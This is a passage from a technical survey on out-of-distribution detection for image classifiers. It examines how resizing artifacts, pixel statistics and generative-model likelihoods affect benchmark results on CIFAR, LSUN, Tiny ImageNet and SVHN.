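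Subsampling may not be the whole explanation. Yang and colleagues shrank Tiny ImageNet's validation images with nearest-neighbour interpolation, and the existing detectors they tried missed more of these than of the test images in the older benchmark. If subsampling were all that mattered, the two sets should have been about equally easy to detect. The older benchmark's released files may have some other peculiarity, or the detectors may have been tuned to them.

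Comparing the Tiny ImageNet files with the original photographs could show whether they were shrunk by subsampling or averaging. Subsampling never creates a new colour, so each pixel in a subsampled file should match one of the four pixels in its original block, apart from any small errors from recompression. Averaging would usually produce colours that don't appear in the block.

### From a visible fault to a detection score

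People can see artifacts in the resized images, but they can't tell by looking whether any detector relied on them, since the scenes are also unfamiliar to the classifier. A classifier might be unaffected by grain that is obvious to a person, or respond to a difference too faint for anyone to see.

Evidence from other tasks shows that neural networks can be sensitive to resizing faults. AFHQ, a dataset of animal faces, had jagged edges caused by inadequate smoothing during shrinking. *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021) reports that these artifacts disrupted the training of its image generators, and describes rebuilding the dataset from the original photographs with one of PIL's smoothing filters. A classifier may be less sensitive to such artifacts because it only has to name the object, whereas a generator has to reproduce the fine structure of its training images.

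*What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) describes a more recent experiment that deals more directly with telling datasets apart. Researchers shrank each photograph to 224×224 pixels, enlarged it to its original size and took the difference between the result and the original. They then trained networks to identify each photograph's dataset from these difference images alone. Three network designs reached between 88% and 89% accuracy, compared with 84% to 87% for the ordinary photographs. The researchers concluded that resizing leaves a recognisable fingerprint of each dataset.

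The experiment does not fully isolate resizing noise, because subtracting a slightly blurred copy from a photograph also leaves the outlines of objects, and the networks may have used some of that content. The networks were also trained on labelled examples from every dataset, whereas the plain softmax baseline was trained only on CIFAR images. The experiment therefore shows that networks can use fine-scale differences between datasets when training rewards it, but not whether detectors on the early benchmarks did so.

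### The arithmetic of the noise sets

For ODIN's two synthetic sets, there is no doubt about the operation, because Liang and colleagues published the recipes. The Gaussian set turns out to be less Gaussian than its name suggests. Its colour values have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 1 before clipping, so the permitted range from 0 to 1 extends only half a standard deviation to either side of the mean. If Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the probability that clipping changes a value to exactly 0 or exactly 1 is

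$$P(X<0)+P(X>1)=2\,\Phi(-0.5)\approx 0.617$$

About 31% of the noise values become 0, another 31% become 1, and the remaining 38% fall between. On average, about 1,900 of an image's 3,072 values are at one of these two extremes. In 23% of the pixels, all three colour channels are at an extreme, so the pixel is pure black, white, red, green, blue, cyan, magenta or yellow. The set therefore partly resembles the Rademacher noise that Hendrycks and colleagues used later, in which every value is at an extreme.

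The average brightness of these images is unremarkable. Each one averages close to 0.5, as many photographs do. Neighbouring pixels are what set them apart. For two independent values with the same distribution, the expected squared difference is twice the variance. Clipping reduces the variance of the Gaussian values from 1 to about 0.185, and values drawn evenly between 0 and 1 have a variance of 1/12:

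$$\mathbb{E}[(X-Y)^2]=2\,\mathrm{Var}(X)\approx\begin{cases}0.37 & \text{Gaussian set}\\ 0.17 & \text{uniform set}\end{cases}$$

In a photograph, neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same surface and have similar values. A typical difference of 0.1 on this scale would give a squared difference of 0.01, about one-seventeenth of the figure for uniform noise and one thirty-seventh of that for Gaussian noise. With a gap this large, the average squared difference over the thousands of neighbouring pairs in an image would separate the noise from almost any photograph.

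The softmax baseline with the CIFAR-100 DenseNet accepted nearly all of the Gaussian noise images as in-distribution, even though their neighbouring pixels differed enormously. The grain in resized LSUN and Tiny ImageNet is much weaker than pure noise, so the fact that it is visible does not prove that it raised any method's detection scores.

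## Scores that use only pixel statistics

Grain in an outlier set can raise a detector's score only if it separates those images from CIFAR photographs. To test how well it does this, several researchers built detectors that measure simple pixel properties without a classifier. On some standard dataset pairs, these detectors matched or beat trained neural networks.

### Total variation as a detector

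After finding the noise in the resized LSUN and Tiny ImageNet files, Tack and colleagues tested whether a very simple measurement could detect it. They used total variation, the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixel values:

$$TV(x)=\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal{N}}(x_i-x_j)^2$$

Here 𝒩 is the set of adjacent pixel pairs. An image of one flat colour has a total variation of zero, and a noisy image has a high one. Their detection score, which they call the smoothness score, is the distance from the average of the M training images:

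$$s(x)=\left|\,TV(x)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}TV(x_m)\right|$$

A high score marks an image as OOD. The detector takes a single number from the training set and uses no class labels. The score rises for unusually smooth images as well as for noisy ones.

A three-by-three patch of grey pixels, which has 12 neighbouring pairs, is enough to show how the score behaves. The last column uses an assumed average total variation of 0.10 for training patches.

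| Patch | Pixel values by row | Total variation | Smoothness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat grey | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 in every row | 0 | 0.10 |
| Smooth ramp | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 in every row | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Ramp with grain | 0.5, 0.4, 0.7; then 0.3, 0.6, 0.5; then 0.5, 0.4, 0.7 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Independent uniform noise | random | about 2 on average | about 1.9 |

The grain in the third row moves each pixel of the ramp up or down by 0.1. Average brightness hardly changes, but total variation rises ninefold. The figure for uniform noise is 12 times one-sixth, the expected squared difference between two independent values.

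Much fainter grain is enough in a whole image. A 32×32 colour image has 5,952 neighbouring pairs across its three colour channels. If neighbours in a clean photograph typically differ by 0.1, its total variation is about 60. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 adds 0.005 to each squared difference on average, which raises the total to about 90. The same noise would add only about 2% to the squared distance between two typical CIFAR images, which Liang and colleagues' MMD depends on.

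The next table gives Tack and colleagues' AUROC figures in percent, with CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset. The right-hand column gives the figures for the maximum softmax probability of an ordinary ResNet classifier. Tack and colleagues rebuilt the sets marked FIX.

| OOD set | Smoothness score | Softmax baseline |
|---|---|---|
| LSUN, resized | 95.70 | 90.7 |
| Tiny ImageNet, resized | 90.53 | 88.3 |
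| SVHN | 85.88 | 88.6 |
| Blends of CIFAR-10 images | 66.17 | 75.4 |
| ImageNet (FIX) | 52.76 | 87.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.14 | 85.8 |
| LSUN (FIX) | 44.13 | 87.5 |

The smoothness score beat the classifier on both of ODIN's resized sets. Tack and colleagues also tested three earlier detectors that learn without class labels, by recognising transformations such as rotation. On resized LSUN, these scored between 89.2% and 92.8%, also below the smoothness score. Only Tack and colleagues' own method scored higher, at 97.5%. A detector that scored 93% on this pair would therefore separate the two datasets less well than the smoothness score, which takes only a few lines of arithmetic to compute.

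CIFAR-100 works as a control because its classes are new to a CIFAR-10 classifier, but its images come from the same collection as CIFAR-10's and have the same resolution. The smoothness score is close to chance on CIFAR-100, so it evidently carries almost no information about object class. The results on the two rebuilt sets are also near 50%. Like the older files, these sets contain scenes and objects that CIFAR-10 lacks, so new content alone does not produce a high smoothness score.

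A detector's result can fall below 50%, as on LSUN (FIX), if the rebuilt LSUN images mostly lie closer to the CIFAR-10 training average than CIFAR-10's own test images do. Those test images include both very smooth skies and very busy scenes, many of them far from the average, so the score would rank the LSUN images as more typical of CIFAR-10.

The 66% for blended images arises because mixing two unrelated photographs in equal parts roughly halves the expected squared difference between neighbouring pixels, making the blends smoother than normal images. SVHN probably scores high for the same reason, since digits on plain backgrounds have large areas of nearly constant colour. The score would then detect SVHN because its images vary less than normal, whereas LSUN images vary more.

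### Three Gaussians and an edge count

A second test discards even the comparison between neighbours. In an appendix to the 2020 conference version of *Detecting semantic anomalies*, Faruk Ahmed and Aaron Courville modelled CIFAR-10 pixels with a mixture of three Gaussian curves for each colour channel. They then used an image's likelihood under this model as the detection score. Their description is brief, but its most natural reading is

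$$\log p(x)=\sum_{c}\sum_{i}\log\sum_{k=1}^{3}\pi_{ck}\,\mathcal{N}(x_{ci};\,\mu_{ck},\sigma_{ck}^2)$$

where x_ci is the value of pixel i in channel c, and π, μ and σ² are the weight, mean and variance of each curve. Such a model contains no shapes, edges or textures. Shuffling an image's pixels would leave its score unchanged.

Ahmed and Courville reported average precision instead of AUROC. When images are flagged in order from most to least suspicious, precision is the share of images flagged so far that are outliers. Average precision is the mean of the precisions measured just after each outlier is flagged. In the toy set of ten images from the first section, the outliers are flagged first, second, third, fifth and eighth. The precisions are 1, 1, 1, 0.8 and 0.625, so average precision is 88.5%, compared with an AUROC of 84%. Random scores give an average precision equal to the share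 of outliers in the test set, which is 50% when the two groups are equally large.

| OOD set, with CIFAR-10 as ID | Average precision, % |
|---|---|
| LSUN, resized | 99.77 |
| iSUN | 99.21 |
| Tiny ImageNet, resized | 99.03 |
| Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 96.84 |
| LSUN, cropped | 58.06 |

A model of individual pixel values detected four of ODIN's five photographic sets almost perfectly. One possible reason is that subsampling preserves very bright and very dark pixels, whereas averaging pulls them towards the middle. That may not fully explain scores above 99%, because photographs already vary widely in brightness and contrast. Ahmed and Courville did not investigate the cause.

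The exception, cropped LSUN, needed a different measurement because the pixel values in its mostly uniform patches are not unusual for CIFAR-10. Ahmed and Courville ran an edge detector over each image and used the total edge strength as the score. Average precision rose to about 87.5% because the patches have fewer edges than CIFAR photographs. This is still far below the figures for the other four sets, and Ahmed and Courville chose the edge score after looking at the files. A detector with one fixed rule might have been less accurate on the other sets.

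The Gaussian model was also tested on a task where only the object differed. Each CIFAR-10 class in turn was removed from training and used as the outlier. The model's average precision was 11.17%, barely above the 10% expected from random scores when one image in ten is an outlier. The softmax baseline reached 34.92% on the same kind of test. The Gaussian model had scored above 99% on three of the cross-dataset pairs, so success on those pairs required almost none of the ability needed to detect a missing class.

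### Higher likelihood for house numbers

Researchers working on generative models were particularly interested in the pair of CIFAR-10 and SVHN. These models learn a probability density p(x) over whole images, without class labels, by maximizing the density of the training images. An obvious detector would flag images with low density. Since the total probability is fixed, one might expect a model trained on the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10 to leave little probability for the house numbers in SVHN.

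Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found the reverse. They trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10 and measured likelihood in bits per dimension:

$$\mathrm{BPD}(x)=-\frac{\log_2 p(x)}{3072}$$

The negative log-likelihood is divided by the number of values in a 32×32 colour image, and a lower result means a higher likelihood. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 bits and SVHN images 2.389. The gap is about 3,300 bits over a whole image, so the model gave house numbers a far higher likelihood than new photographs of the classes it had trained on. The same happened with two other kinds of generative model, with five Glow models averaged together, and at every stage of training. However, a Glow model trained on SVHN gave CIFAR-10 images a lower likelihood than SVHN images.

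A model with one variable shows how this can come about. Suppose the training data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the model learns it exactly. Points with mean 0 and variance v have an average log density of

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi)-\tfrac{v}{2}$$

If the training data follow a standard normal distribution, their average log density under that distribution is −1.42. Outliers with the same mean and a variance of 0.25 have a higher average, −1.04, because they mostly fall near the peak of the curve, while the training data include more points from its tails.

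Nalisnick and colleagues argued that SVHN lies inside CIFAR-10 in a similar way. For two datasets with the same average image x₀, they approximated the gap in likelihood by a second-order expansion:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{SVHN}}[\log p]-\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{CIFAR}}[\log p]\approx\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\!\left\{\nabla^2\log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_{\mathrm{SVHN}}-\Sigma_{\mathrm{CIFAR}})\right\}$$

Each Σ describes how a dataset's pixels vary around the average image. In a simplified version of Glow, the expression needs only the variance in each colour channel, summed over the 1,024 pixel positions. These sums are 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10 and 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN. Inserting them gives

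$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\left(12.3\,\alpha_1^2+6.5\,\alpha_2^2+14.5\,\alpha_3^2\right)$$

where σ² and the α values depend on the model's design and training. Because every term is a square with a positive coefficient, the result cannot be negative whatever the network has learned. The approximation therefore predicts a higher likelihood for SVHN from the pixel variances alone.

Nalisnick and colleagues called the approximation crude. It assumes that the average images match. They overlap considerably, but at some positions they differ by tens of brightness levels out of 256. The formula also applies only to the simplified model. In the full version of Glow, most of the gap came from a term that measures how strongly the network stretches the space around an image. Another experiment supports the explanation more directly. Nalisnick and colleagues moved pixel values towards mid-grey, which lowers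 variance and leaves the subject unchanged, and likelihood rose for both CIFAR-10 and SVHN images.

Whether SVHN received higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 depended on the generative model. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Neural Rendering Generative Models* (2019) reports a lower average likelihood for SVHN, although the two ranges overlapped heavily. The likelihoods still depended on pixel mean and variance, and images with dull backgrounds and values close to the average had the highest likelihoods.

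### Likelihood and file size

In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) related an image's likelihood to its compressed file size. They took images of uniform random noise, averaged them over blocks of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels a side, and enlarged the results back to full size, so that each set was simpler than the one before. The likelihood from a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 rose at each step. Since none of the images depicted anything, the increase must have come from the falling complexity of the pixels.

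Serrà and colleagues compressed images from a dozen datasets with lossless formats such as PNG. Detailed photographs take many bits to store, while images of a single colour take very few. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between compressed size and likelihood was below −0.9. They concluded that replacing the likelihood with the negative of the file size would give almost the same detection results.

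Their remedy was to subtract the complexity. If ℓ(x) is the log-likelihood and L(x) the compressed size, both in bits per dimension, the corrected score is

$$S(x)=-\ell(x)-L(x)$$

A higher corrected score marks an image as more likely to be OOD. Suppose a model trained on photographs uses 3.5 bits per dimension to encode a photograph and 2.4 to encode a house number, while a general-purpose compressor uses 4.5 and 2.9. Likelihood alone ranks the house number as more familiar. Subtracting the compressor's bits from the model's gives corrected scores of −1.0 for the photograph and −0.5 for the house number. The house number now ranks as more unusual because the model improves on the compressor by less for it than for the photograph.

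The table gives AUROC in percent for Glow and for PixelCNN++, a model that predicts each pixel from earlier ones. Both trained on CIFAR-10.

| OOD set | Glow, likelihood | Glow, corrected | PixelCNN++, likelihood | PixelCNN++, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-colour images | 2.4 | 100.0 | 0.6 | 100.0 |
| SVHN | 8.3 | 95.0 | 8.3 | 92.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.2 | 73.6 | 52.6 | 53.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3 | 71.6 | 64.2 | 58.9 |
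| Uniform noise | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10 test images | 56.4 | 61.8 | 50.6 | 51.4 |

Reversing the ranking would turn an AUROC of 8.3% into 91.7%, so likelihood separates SVHN from CIFAR-10 very well but puts them in the wrong order. Because likelihood correlates with file size, a detector that flagged every image with an unusually small PNG file would probably do nearly as well. A researcher who chose the direction of such a score after seeing the outliers could report a high AUROC on this pair without using a neural network.

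Serrà and colleagues compared each outlier set with CIFAR-10's training images rather than its test images. The corrected Glow score therefore reached 61.8% even on new photographs of familiar classes (bottom row), where a good detector should stay at 50%. Part of its 73.6% on CIFAR-100 probably has the same cause, since a model usually fits its training images slightly better than unseen ones. PixelCNN++ shows almost no such gap, and its corrected score on CIFAR-100 was only 53.5%. The correction removed most of the problem with SVHN but gave PixelCNN++ little ability to recognise new classes.

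### Background pixels and object pixels

Ren, Liu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from genetics in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019). They were trying to recognise DNA from unknown bacteria and found that a sequence's likelihood depended heavily on its proportion of the bases G and C. That proportion describes the sequence as a whole and carries little information about the patterns that identify a species. They suspected that background pixels had the same effect in images.

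Their argument divides an input into a background part x_B and a semantic part x_S, and assumes that the two arise independently:

$$p(x)=p(x_B)\,p(x_S)$$

If the background fills most of the image, p(x_B) dominates the product. To cancel it, they trained a second model on copies of the training images in which they had replaced a random share of the pixel values, usually between 10% and 20%. The replacements destroy objects but keep the general statistics. The detection score is the ratio of the two likelihoods:

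$$\mathrm{LLR}(x)=\log\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\theta_0}(x)}\approx\log p_\theta(x_S)-\log p_{\theta_0}(x_S)$$

where θ denotes the ordinary model and θ₀ the background model. The approximation holds only if both capture the background equally well. With CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset and SVHN as the outliers, AUROC rose from 9.5% for plain likelihood to 93.1% for the ratio.

The clearest support for their diagnosis comes from smaller greyscale images. A PixelCNN++ model trained on Fashion-MNIST gave higher likelihoods to MNIST's handwritten digits than to the clothing images it was trained to model. The likelihood correlated with the share of black pixels in an image at 0.85, and using the likelihood ratio instead raised AUROC from about 9% to above 99%. CIFAR photographs have no uniform background to measure, so the equivalent claim about them rests mainly on the improvement in AUROC. Ren and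 colleagues also tuned the method for CIFAR-10 on greyscale versions of its images. These show the same objects without colour, a covariate shift, so the tuning rewarded sensitivity to a change in appearance.

*Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) treats Ren and colleagues' ratio and Serrà and colleagues' corrected score as versions of the same test. Both compare the trained model with a stand-in for the unknown distribution of outliers. Ren and colleagues train the stand-in, and Serrà and colleagues use a file compressor. A practical drawback of training the stand-in, according to the introductory text *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), is that the user has to identify the background statistics and fit a model to them.

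The ratio can also fail to help. *Resultant* (2024) derives its advantage over plain likelihood as

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{OOD}}[\log p_{\theta_0}(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ID}}[\log p_{\theta_0}(x)]$$

This is positive only when the background model gives outliers a higher likelihood than ID images. SVHN meets the condition because its images are simple. Grainy images such as those in resized LSUN probably don't, since noise is hard for any model to predict. For those images, the correction could remove a useful signal. The fall from 64.2% to 58.9% for Tiny ImageNet under PixelCNN++ in Serrà and colleagues' results is consistent with this.

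### How flows predict pixels from their neighbours

Neither file size nor background share explains why a network with millions of parameters would learn such simple properties. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, looked for the reason inside the models. Glow is a normalizing flow, a network that turns an image into random-looking numbers through a series of reversible steps. Each step, called a coupling layer, splits the values into two groups, for example the black and white squares of a chessboard. It leaves one group unchanged and transforms the other:

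$$y_{\mathrm{change}}=\big(x_{\mathrm{change}}+t(x_{\mathrm{id}})\big)\odot\exp\big(s(x_{\mathrm{id}})\big)$$

Here x_id is the unchanged group, s and t are outputs of a small network that receives only that group, and ⊙ denotes elementwise multiplication. The log-likelihood includes the sum of the s values, so training favours a large s. But a large s also magnifies the term in brackets, and the final values have to stay small, so s can be large only if −t accurately predicts the hidden pixels.

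Suppose a hidden pixel has a value of 0.60 and the prediction from its neighbours is 0.58. The difference of 0.02 can grow by a factor of 50 before it reaches 1, which adds ln 50, or about 3.9, to the log-likelihood. If the prediction is 0.40, the difference is 0.20 and can grow only by a factor of 5, which adds about 1.6. An image in which every pixel resembles its neighbours therefore gets a high likelihood regardless of what it shows.

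Kirichenko and colleagues confirmed that the predictions transfer between datasets. Layers trained only on clothing pictures accurately filled in hidden pixels of handwritten digits, and flows trained on faces predicted house numbers better than faces. When they restricted the small network so that it could no longer easily copy local colours, the clothing model gave digits a lower likelihood than clothing. The restriction helped less for the face model, which still gave house numbers a slightly higher likelihood than faces.

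They also replaced the raw pixels with 1,792 features from a classifier trained on ImageNet, which should describe content better. A flow trained on the CIFAR-10 features then gave SVHN lower likelihoods than CIFAR-10 on average, with an AUROC of 73%. The order was now correct, but reversing the pixel likelihood would separate the two datasets better. On this pair, low-level simplicity may be an easier cue than the difference between digits and animals.

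Total variation, compressed size and flow likelihood all depend largely on how well a pixel's neighbours predict it, so their agreement about SVHN does not count as three independent findings. SVHN images are smooth because close-up photographs of house numbers contain little detail, whereas the grain in the resized LSUN files comes from poor resizing. More careful resizing would remove that grain but would not change the smoothness of SVHN.

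### Identifying the dataset an image came from

The idea that datasets carry recognisable signatures is older than these benchmarks. In 2011, Torralba and Efros published an experiment called "Name That Dataset". According to *What Are We Really Measuring?*, they trained a simple classifier on low-level descriptions of images from 12 well-known datasets, and it identified the source dataset far more often than chance. They attributed this to differences in scene content, photographic style and framing, which would make the signature partly semantic.

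Liu and He later repeated the dataset-identification test with modern networks and three large collections of web images, where guessing would give 33% accuracy. Their main model reached 84.7%, while 20 human experts averaged 45.4%. A network with only about 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%. People are good at recognising subjects and styles, so their poor result suggests that the networks were using something people overlook.

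The resizing experiment from 2026, described in the previous section, was an attempt to identify it. One of its networks, ConvNeXt V2, reached 88.46% on the difference images, or residuals, against 84.21% on the ordinary photographs. Amir Hossein Saleknia and Mohammad Sabokrou, who ran the experiment, interpreted the residuals as artifacts of resizing. If D is the reduction to 224×224 pixels and U the enlargement, the residual, apart from its sign, is

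$$r=x-U(D(x))$$

For a photograph with 640 pixels a side, r also contains real detail too fine for the smaller grid, such as hair, leaves and small print. For an original with only 100 pixels a side, the first step enlarges the image and loses very little, so the residual r is nearly blank. The residual therefore reflects the original size of the image and its real fine texture, as well as any resizing fault.

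Two other experiments in the same paper help to separate these possibilities. In one, Saleknia and Sabokrou generated textures with no recognisable content at two sizes and gave them to the networks trained on photographs. ConvNeXt V2 assigned 808 of 1,000 textures of 100×100 pixels to DataComp, the collection in which images of that size are most common. It assigned 510 of 1,000 textures of 640×640 pixels to CC, which has the most images of that size. Since the textures depicted nothing, their original size must have influenced the answers. In the other experiment, accuracy fell from 84.21% to 70.91% when they reduced every photograph to 112×112 pixels before enlarging it to 224×224. Reducing the photographs removes real detail as well as resizing traces, so this drop is ambiguous in the same way as the results from the residuals.

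The textures are the better evidence that a network can detect how an image was processed, at least when it is trained to identify the image's source.

### A sufficient cue may go unused

Most classifier-based detectors on the early benchmarks were not trained in a way that rewarded using image grain. Training on CIFAR-10 rewards a network for distinguishing classes such as frogs and trucks, and grain does not help with this task. A smoothness score of 95.7% on resized LSUN therefore shows that pixel statistics can separate the dataset pair, but it does not show that any particular detector relied on them.

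Detectors sometimes fail to use a cue that would be enough to separate two datasets. The CIFAR-100 softmax baseline accepted Gaussian noise that total variation would have easily detected. Flows trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10 alone also failed to separate it from SVHN, although a flow with the same capacity did so when Kirichenko and colleagues trained it to raise likelihood on CIFAR-10 and lower it on SVHN.

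Tack and colleagues' figures also suggest that the grain may have contributed only a little to the plain classifier's score. Between resized LSUN and LSUN (FIX), the total variation score fell by more than 51 points, while the classifier's softmax baseline fell by about 3, from 90.7% to 87.5%. For the ImageNet sets, the baseline fell by less than 1 point. The classifier still reached 85.8% on CIFAR-100, where total variation is useless, so it clearly had other information to use.

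However, the rebuilt sets also contain different photographs, so that comparison does not isolate the effect of the grain. Tiny ImageNet includes dogs, cats, frogs and birds, which a CIFAR-10 classifier should accept with confidence, and this lowers the baseline's AUROC. Tack and colleagues removed several familiar classes when they built ImageNet (FIX), which should raise it. Removing the grain and removing familiar objects may therefore have had opposite effects on the AUROC, and a net change of less than 1 point could hide a larger effect of the grain. The result is also weak evidence about ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector, which use the network differently from the softmax baseline and may be more sensitive to fine texture.

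## Reprocessing the same images and testing the detectors again

Replacing an old outlier set with a rebuilt one usually changes both the photographs and their processing. To avoid this, two groups of researchers kept the same photographs and changed only the processing. One group shrank the same LSUN scenes in four ways, and the other cut a black frame off the cropped images in ODIN's release.

### Four versions of the same scenes

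The first experiment appears in *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring*, by Rushil Anirudh and Jayaraman Thiagarajan. They shrank 10,000 LSUN test scenes to 32×32 pixels with Pillow, the current version of the PIL image library, once with each of four interpolation methods. Nearest-neighbour interpolation leaves aliasing, while the other three methods smooth the image. When Pillow shrinks an image eightfold, its bilinear filter covers a region 16 original pixels across, its bicubic filter 32, and its Lanczos filter 48.

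Anirudh and Thiagarajan trained ResNet-34 classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and ran the softmax baseline and three other detectors on every copy:

- **The energy score** is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. Unlike the top softmax probability, it rises when every logit rises by the same amount.
- **The Gram-matrix detector** compares patterns in the network's internal features with those of the training images. It comes from Sastry and Oore (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices*.
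- **AMP** is Anirudh and Thiagarajan's own method. The network receives a random training image, called an anchor, together with the difference between the test image and the anchor. AMP repeats the prediction with several anchors and lowers the network's confidence when the answers vary.

The table gives FPR95 in percent.

| ID dataset | Detector | Nearest-neighbour | Bilinear | Bicubic | Lanczos |
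|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Softmax baseline | 41.5 | 47.8 | 45.5 | 45.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Energy | 28.6 | 34.5 | 33.0 | 32.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gram matrix | 1.8 | 46.2 | 49.0 | 46.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | AMP | 7.1 | 13.0 | 13.9 | 14.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | Softmax baseline | 69.0 | 80.0 | 84.0 | 84.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Energy | 52.4 | 84.9 | 83.3 | 81.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | Gram matrix | 38.7 | 78.1 | 77.6 | 76.0 |
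| CIFAR-100 | AMP | 51.1 | 75.4 | 74.0 | 71.8 |

The Gram-matrix detector with CIFAR-10 shows the largest change. It accepted about 180 of the 10,000 scenes in the nearest-neighbour copy and about 4,620 in the bilinear copy. The threshold was the same both times, so at least about 4,440 scenes went from flagged to accepted while still showing the same bedroom or bridge. Without the aliasing, the unfamiliar content of those scenes was not enough for the detector to flag them.

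The softmax baseline with CIFAR-10 changed much less. Its FPR95 rose by 4 to 6 points, and its AUROC fell from 94.0% to about 92%. Tack and colleagues had found a similarly small drop between ODIN's resized LSUN and their rebuilt version, but those two sets contained different photographs. The grain still contributed little to the softmax score when the photographs were held fixed.

The choice of interpolation also changed which detector looked better. On the nearest-neighbour copy, the share of outliers the Gram-matrix detector missed was about 40 percentage points lower than the baseline's. On the three smoothed copies, the two detectors had nearly the same FPR95, and the Gram-matrix detector's AUROC was slightly lower on all three.

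With CIFAR-100 as the training set, FPR95 rose for all four detectors, by 11 to 15 points for the baseline, 21 to 24 for AMP, 29 to 33 for energy and 37 to 39 for the Gram-matrix detector. The baseline's resistance to grain therefore depends on the training set. The energy score also lost its advantage, with an AUROC of 74.9% to 76.8% on the smoothed copies, compared with about 80% for the baseline.

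For the same detector and training set, results from the three smoothing filters were never more than 4 points apart, so the finding does not depend on a particular filter. Anirudh and Thiagarajan report one figure for each combination, without a spread over repeated training runs, so differences of a point or two may be chance. The smoothed scenes may also still differ from CIFAR images in sharpness or compression, so their scores are a better but still imperfect guide to how well a detector recognises new content.

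### The average column and ODIN's files

The paper's own table has an "Average" column that does not match the four columns beside it. For the Gram-matrix detector with CIFAR-10 it gives 25.6%, while the four figures above average 35.8%. The numbers agree if the average covers six sets, namely these four plus ODIN's resized and cropped versions of LSUN, whose results are in the appendix:

$$\frac{1.8+46.2+49.0+46.3+1.8+8.3}{6}\approx 25.6$$

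The same calculation reproduces the averages for the softmax baseline and AMP. The column therefore averages results on the smoothed copies, a second grainy set and a set of cropped patches, and it makes the Gram-matrix detector look better than it was on clean images.

The appendix also adds to the evidence that Liang and colleagues shrank their images by subsampling. On ODIN's resized LSUN, the Gram-matrix detector had an FPR95 of 1.8% with CIFAR-10 and 38.6% with CIFAR-100. On the new nearest-neighbour copy, the figures were 1.8% and 38.7%. The scores are nearly identical, although two sets can produce equal scores without containing the same pixels.

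### How the Gram-matrix score works

Each layer of a convolutional network produces a number of channels. A channel is a grid of values that records how strongly some pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle, appears at each position in the image. Sastry and Oore write the output of layer l as a matrix F_l with one row per channel and one column per position. The Gram matrix is

$$G_l = F_l F_l^\top$$

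To get the entry for two channels, one multiplies their values at each position and adds up the products. The entry is large when both patterns are strong in the same places. A layer with two channels and four positions might give

$$F=\begin{pmatrix}1&2&0&1\\0&1&1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad FF^\top=\begin{pmatrix}6&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix}$$

Rearranging the four columns of F leaves the result unchanged, so the Gram matrix describes which patterns occur together and how strongly, but not where they are in the image. Sastry and Oore point out that other researchers often use it to represent texture and style.

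They also compute higher-order versions. Order p raises every value in F to the power p, multiplies the matrices as before and takes the p-th root of each entry:

$$G_l^p=\left(F_l^p\,(F_l^p)^\top\right)^{1/p}$$

In the example, the entry for the first channel paired with itself is 6 at order 1. At order 10 it is about 4, the square of the channel's largest value. High orders therefore depend mostly on the strongest responses. Sastry and Oore added high orders after finding that many tiny responses could add up to an ordinary-looking total and hide an outlier. They use all orders from 1 to 10.

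To set up the detector, they run the training images through the network and group them by predicted class. For each class, they record the smallest and largest value of every Gram entry. A test image is then compared with the ranges for its own predicted class. An entry with value v contributes

$$\delta=\begin{cases}0 & \min\le v\le\max\\[2pt] \dfrac{\min-v}{|\min|} & v<\min\\[6pt] \dfrac{v-\max}{|\max|} & v>\max\end{cases}$$

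If images classified as frogs had values between 2 and 8 for some entry, a test value of 5 would add nothing and a value of 12 would add 0.5. The detector sums these deviations within each layer to get δ_l(x) and combines the layers as

$$\Delta(x)=\sum_l \frac{\delta_l(x)}{\mathbb{E}[\delta_l]}$$

The method divides each layer's deviation by that layer's average deviation on held-out ID images, which puts the layers on a common scale. It then adds up the results and treats an image with a high total as an outlier. One of its main attractions was that it needs no OOD images for tuning.

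This design suggests why grain would matter so much. Because each Gram entry sums over all positions, faint grain across the whole image can push many early-layer entries outside the ranges recorded for the smoother CIFAR photographs. But an image with ordinary texture may stay within most of those ranges even if it shows an unfamiliar object.

Sastry and Oore's results fit this explanation. When they built detectors from one part of the network at a time, earlier parts separated ID from OOD images better than later parts for every dataset pair they tried. The difference was larger for CIFAR-100 than for CIFAR-10. This result and the similar one by Lee and colleagues are weaker evidence than the interpolation experiment, which held the scenes fixed.

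Anirudh and Thiagarajan left out the division by each layer's average deviation to avoid setting aside validation images. With CIFAR-10 this probably made little difference, since omitting the division raised FPR95 only from 0.4% to 2.0% in Sastry and Oore's tests on resized LSUN with a ResNet. With CIFAR-100, however, it raised FPR95 from 3.0% to 37.6% in the same tests. The CIFAR-100 rows above therefore come from a much weaker detector than the original, and the experiment does not show how the original would have performed on the smoothed scenes.

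### How the Mahalanobis detector uses early layers

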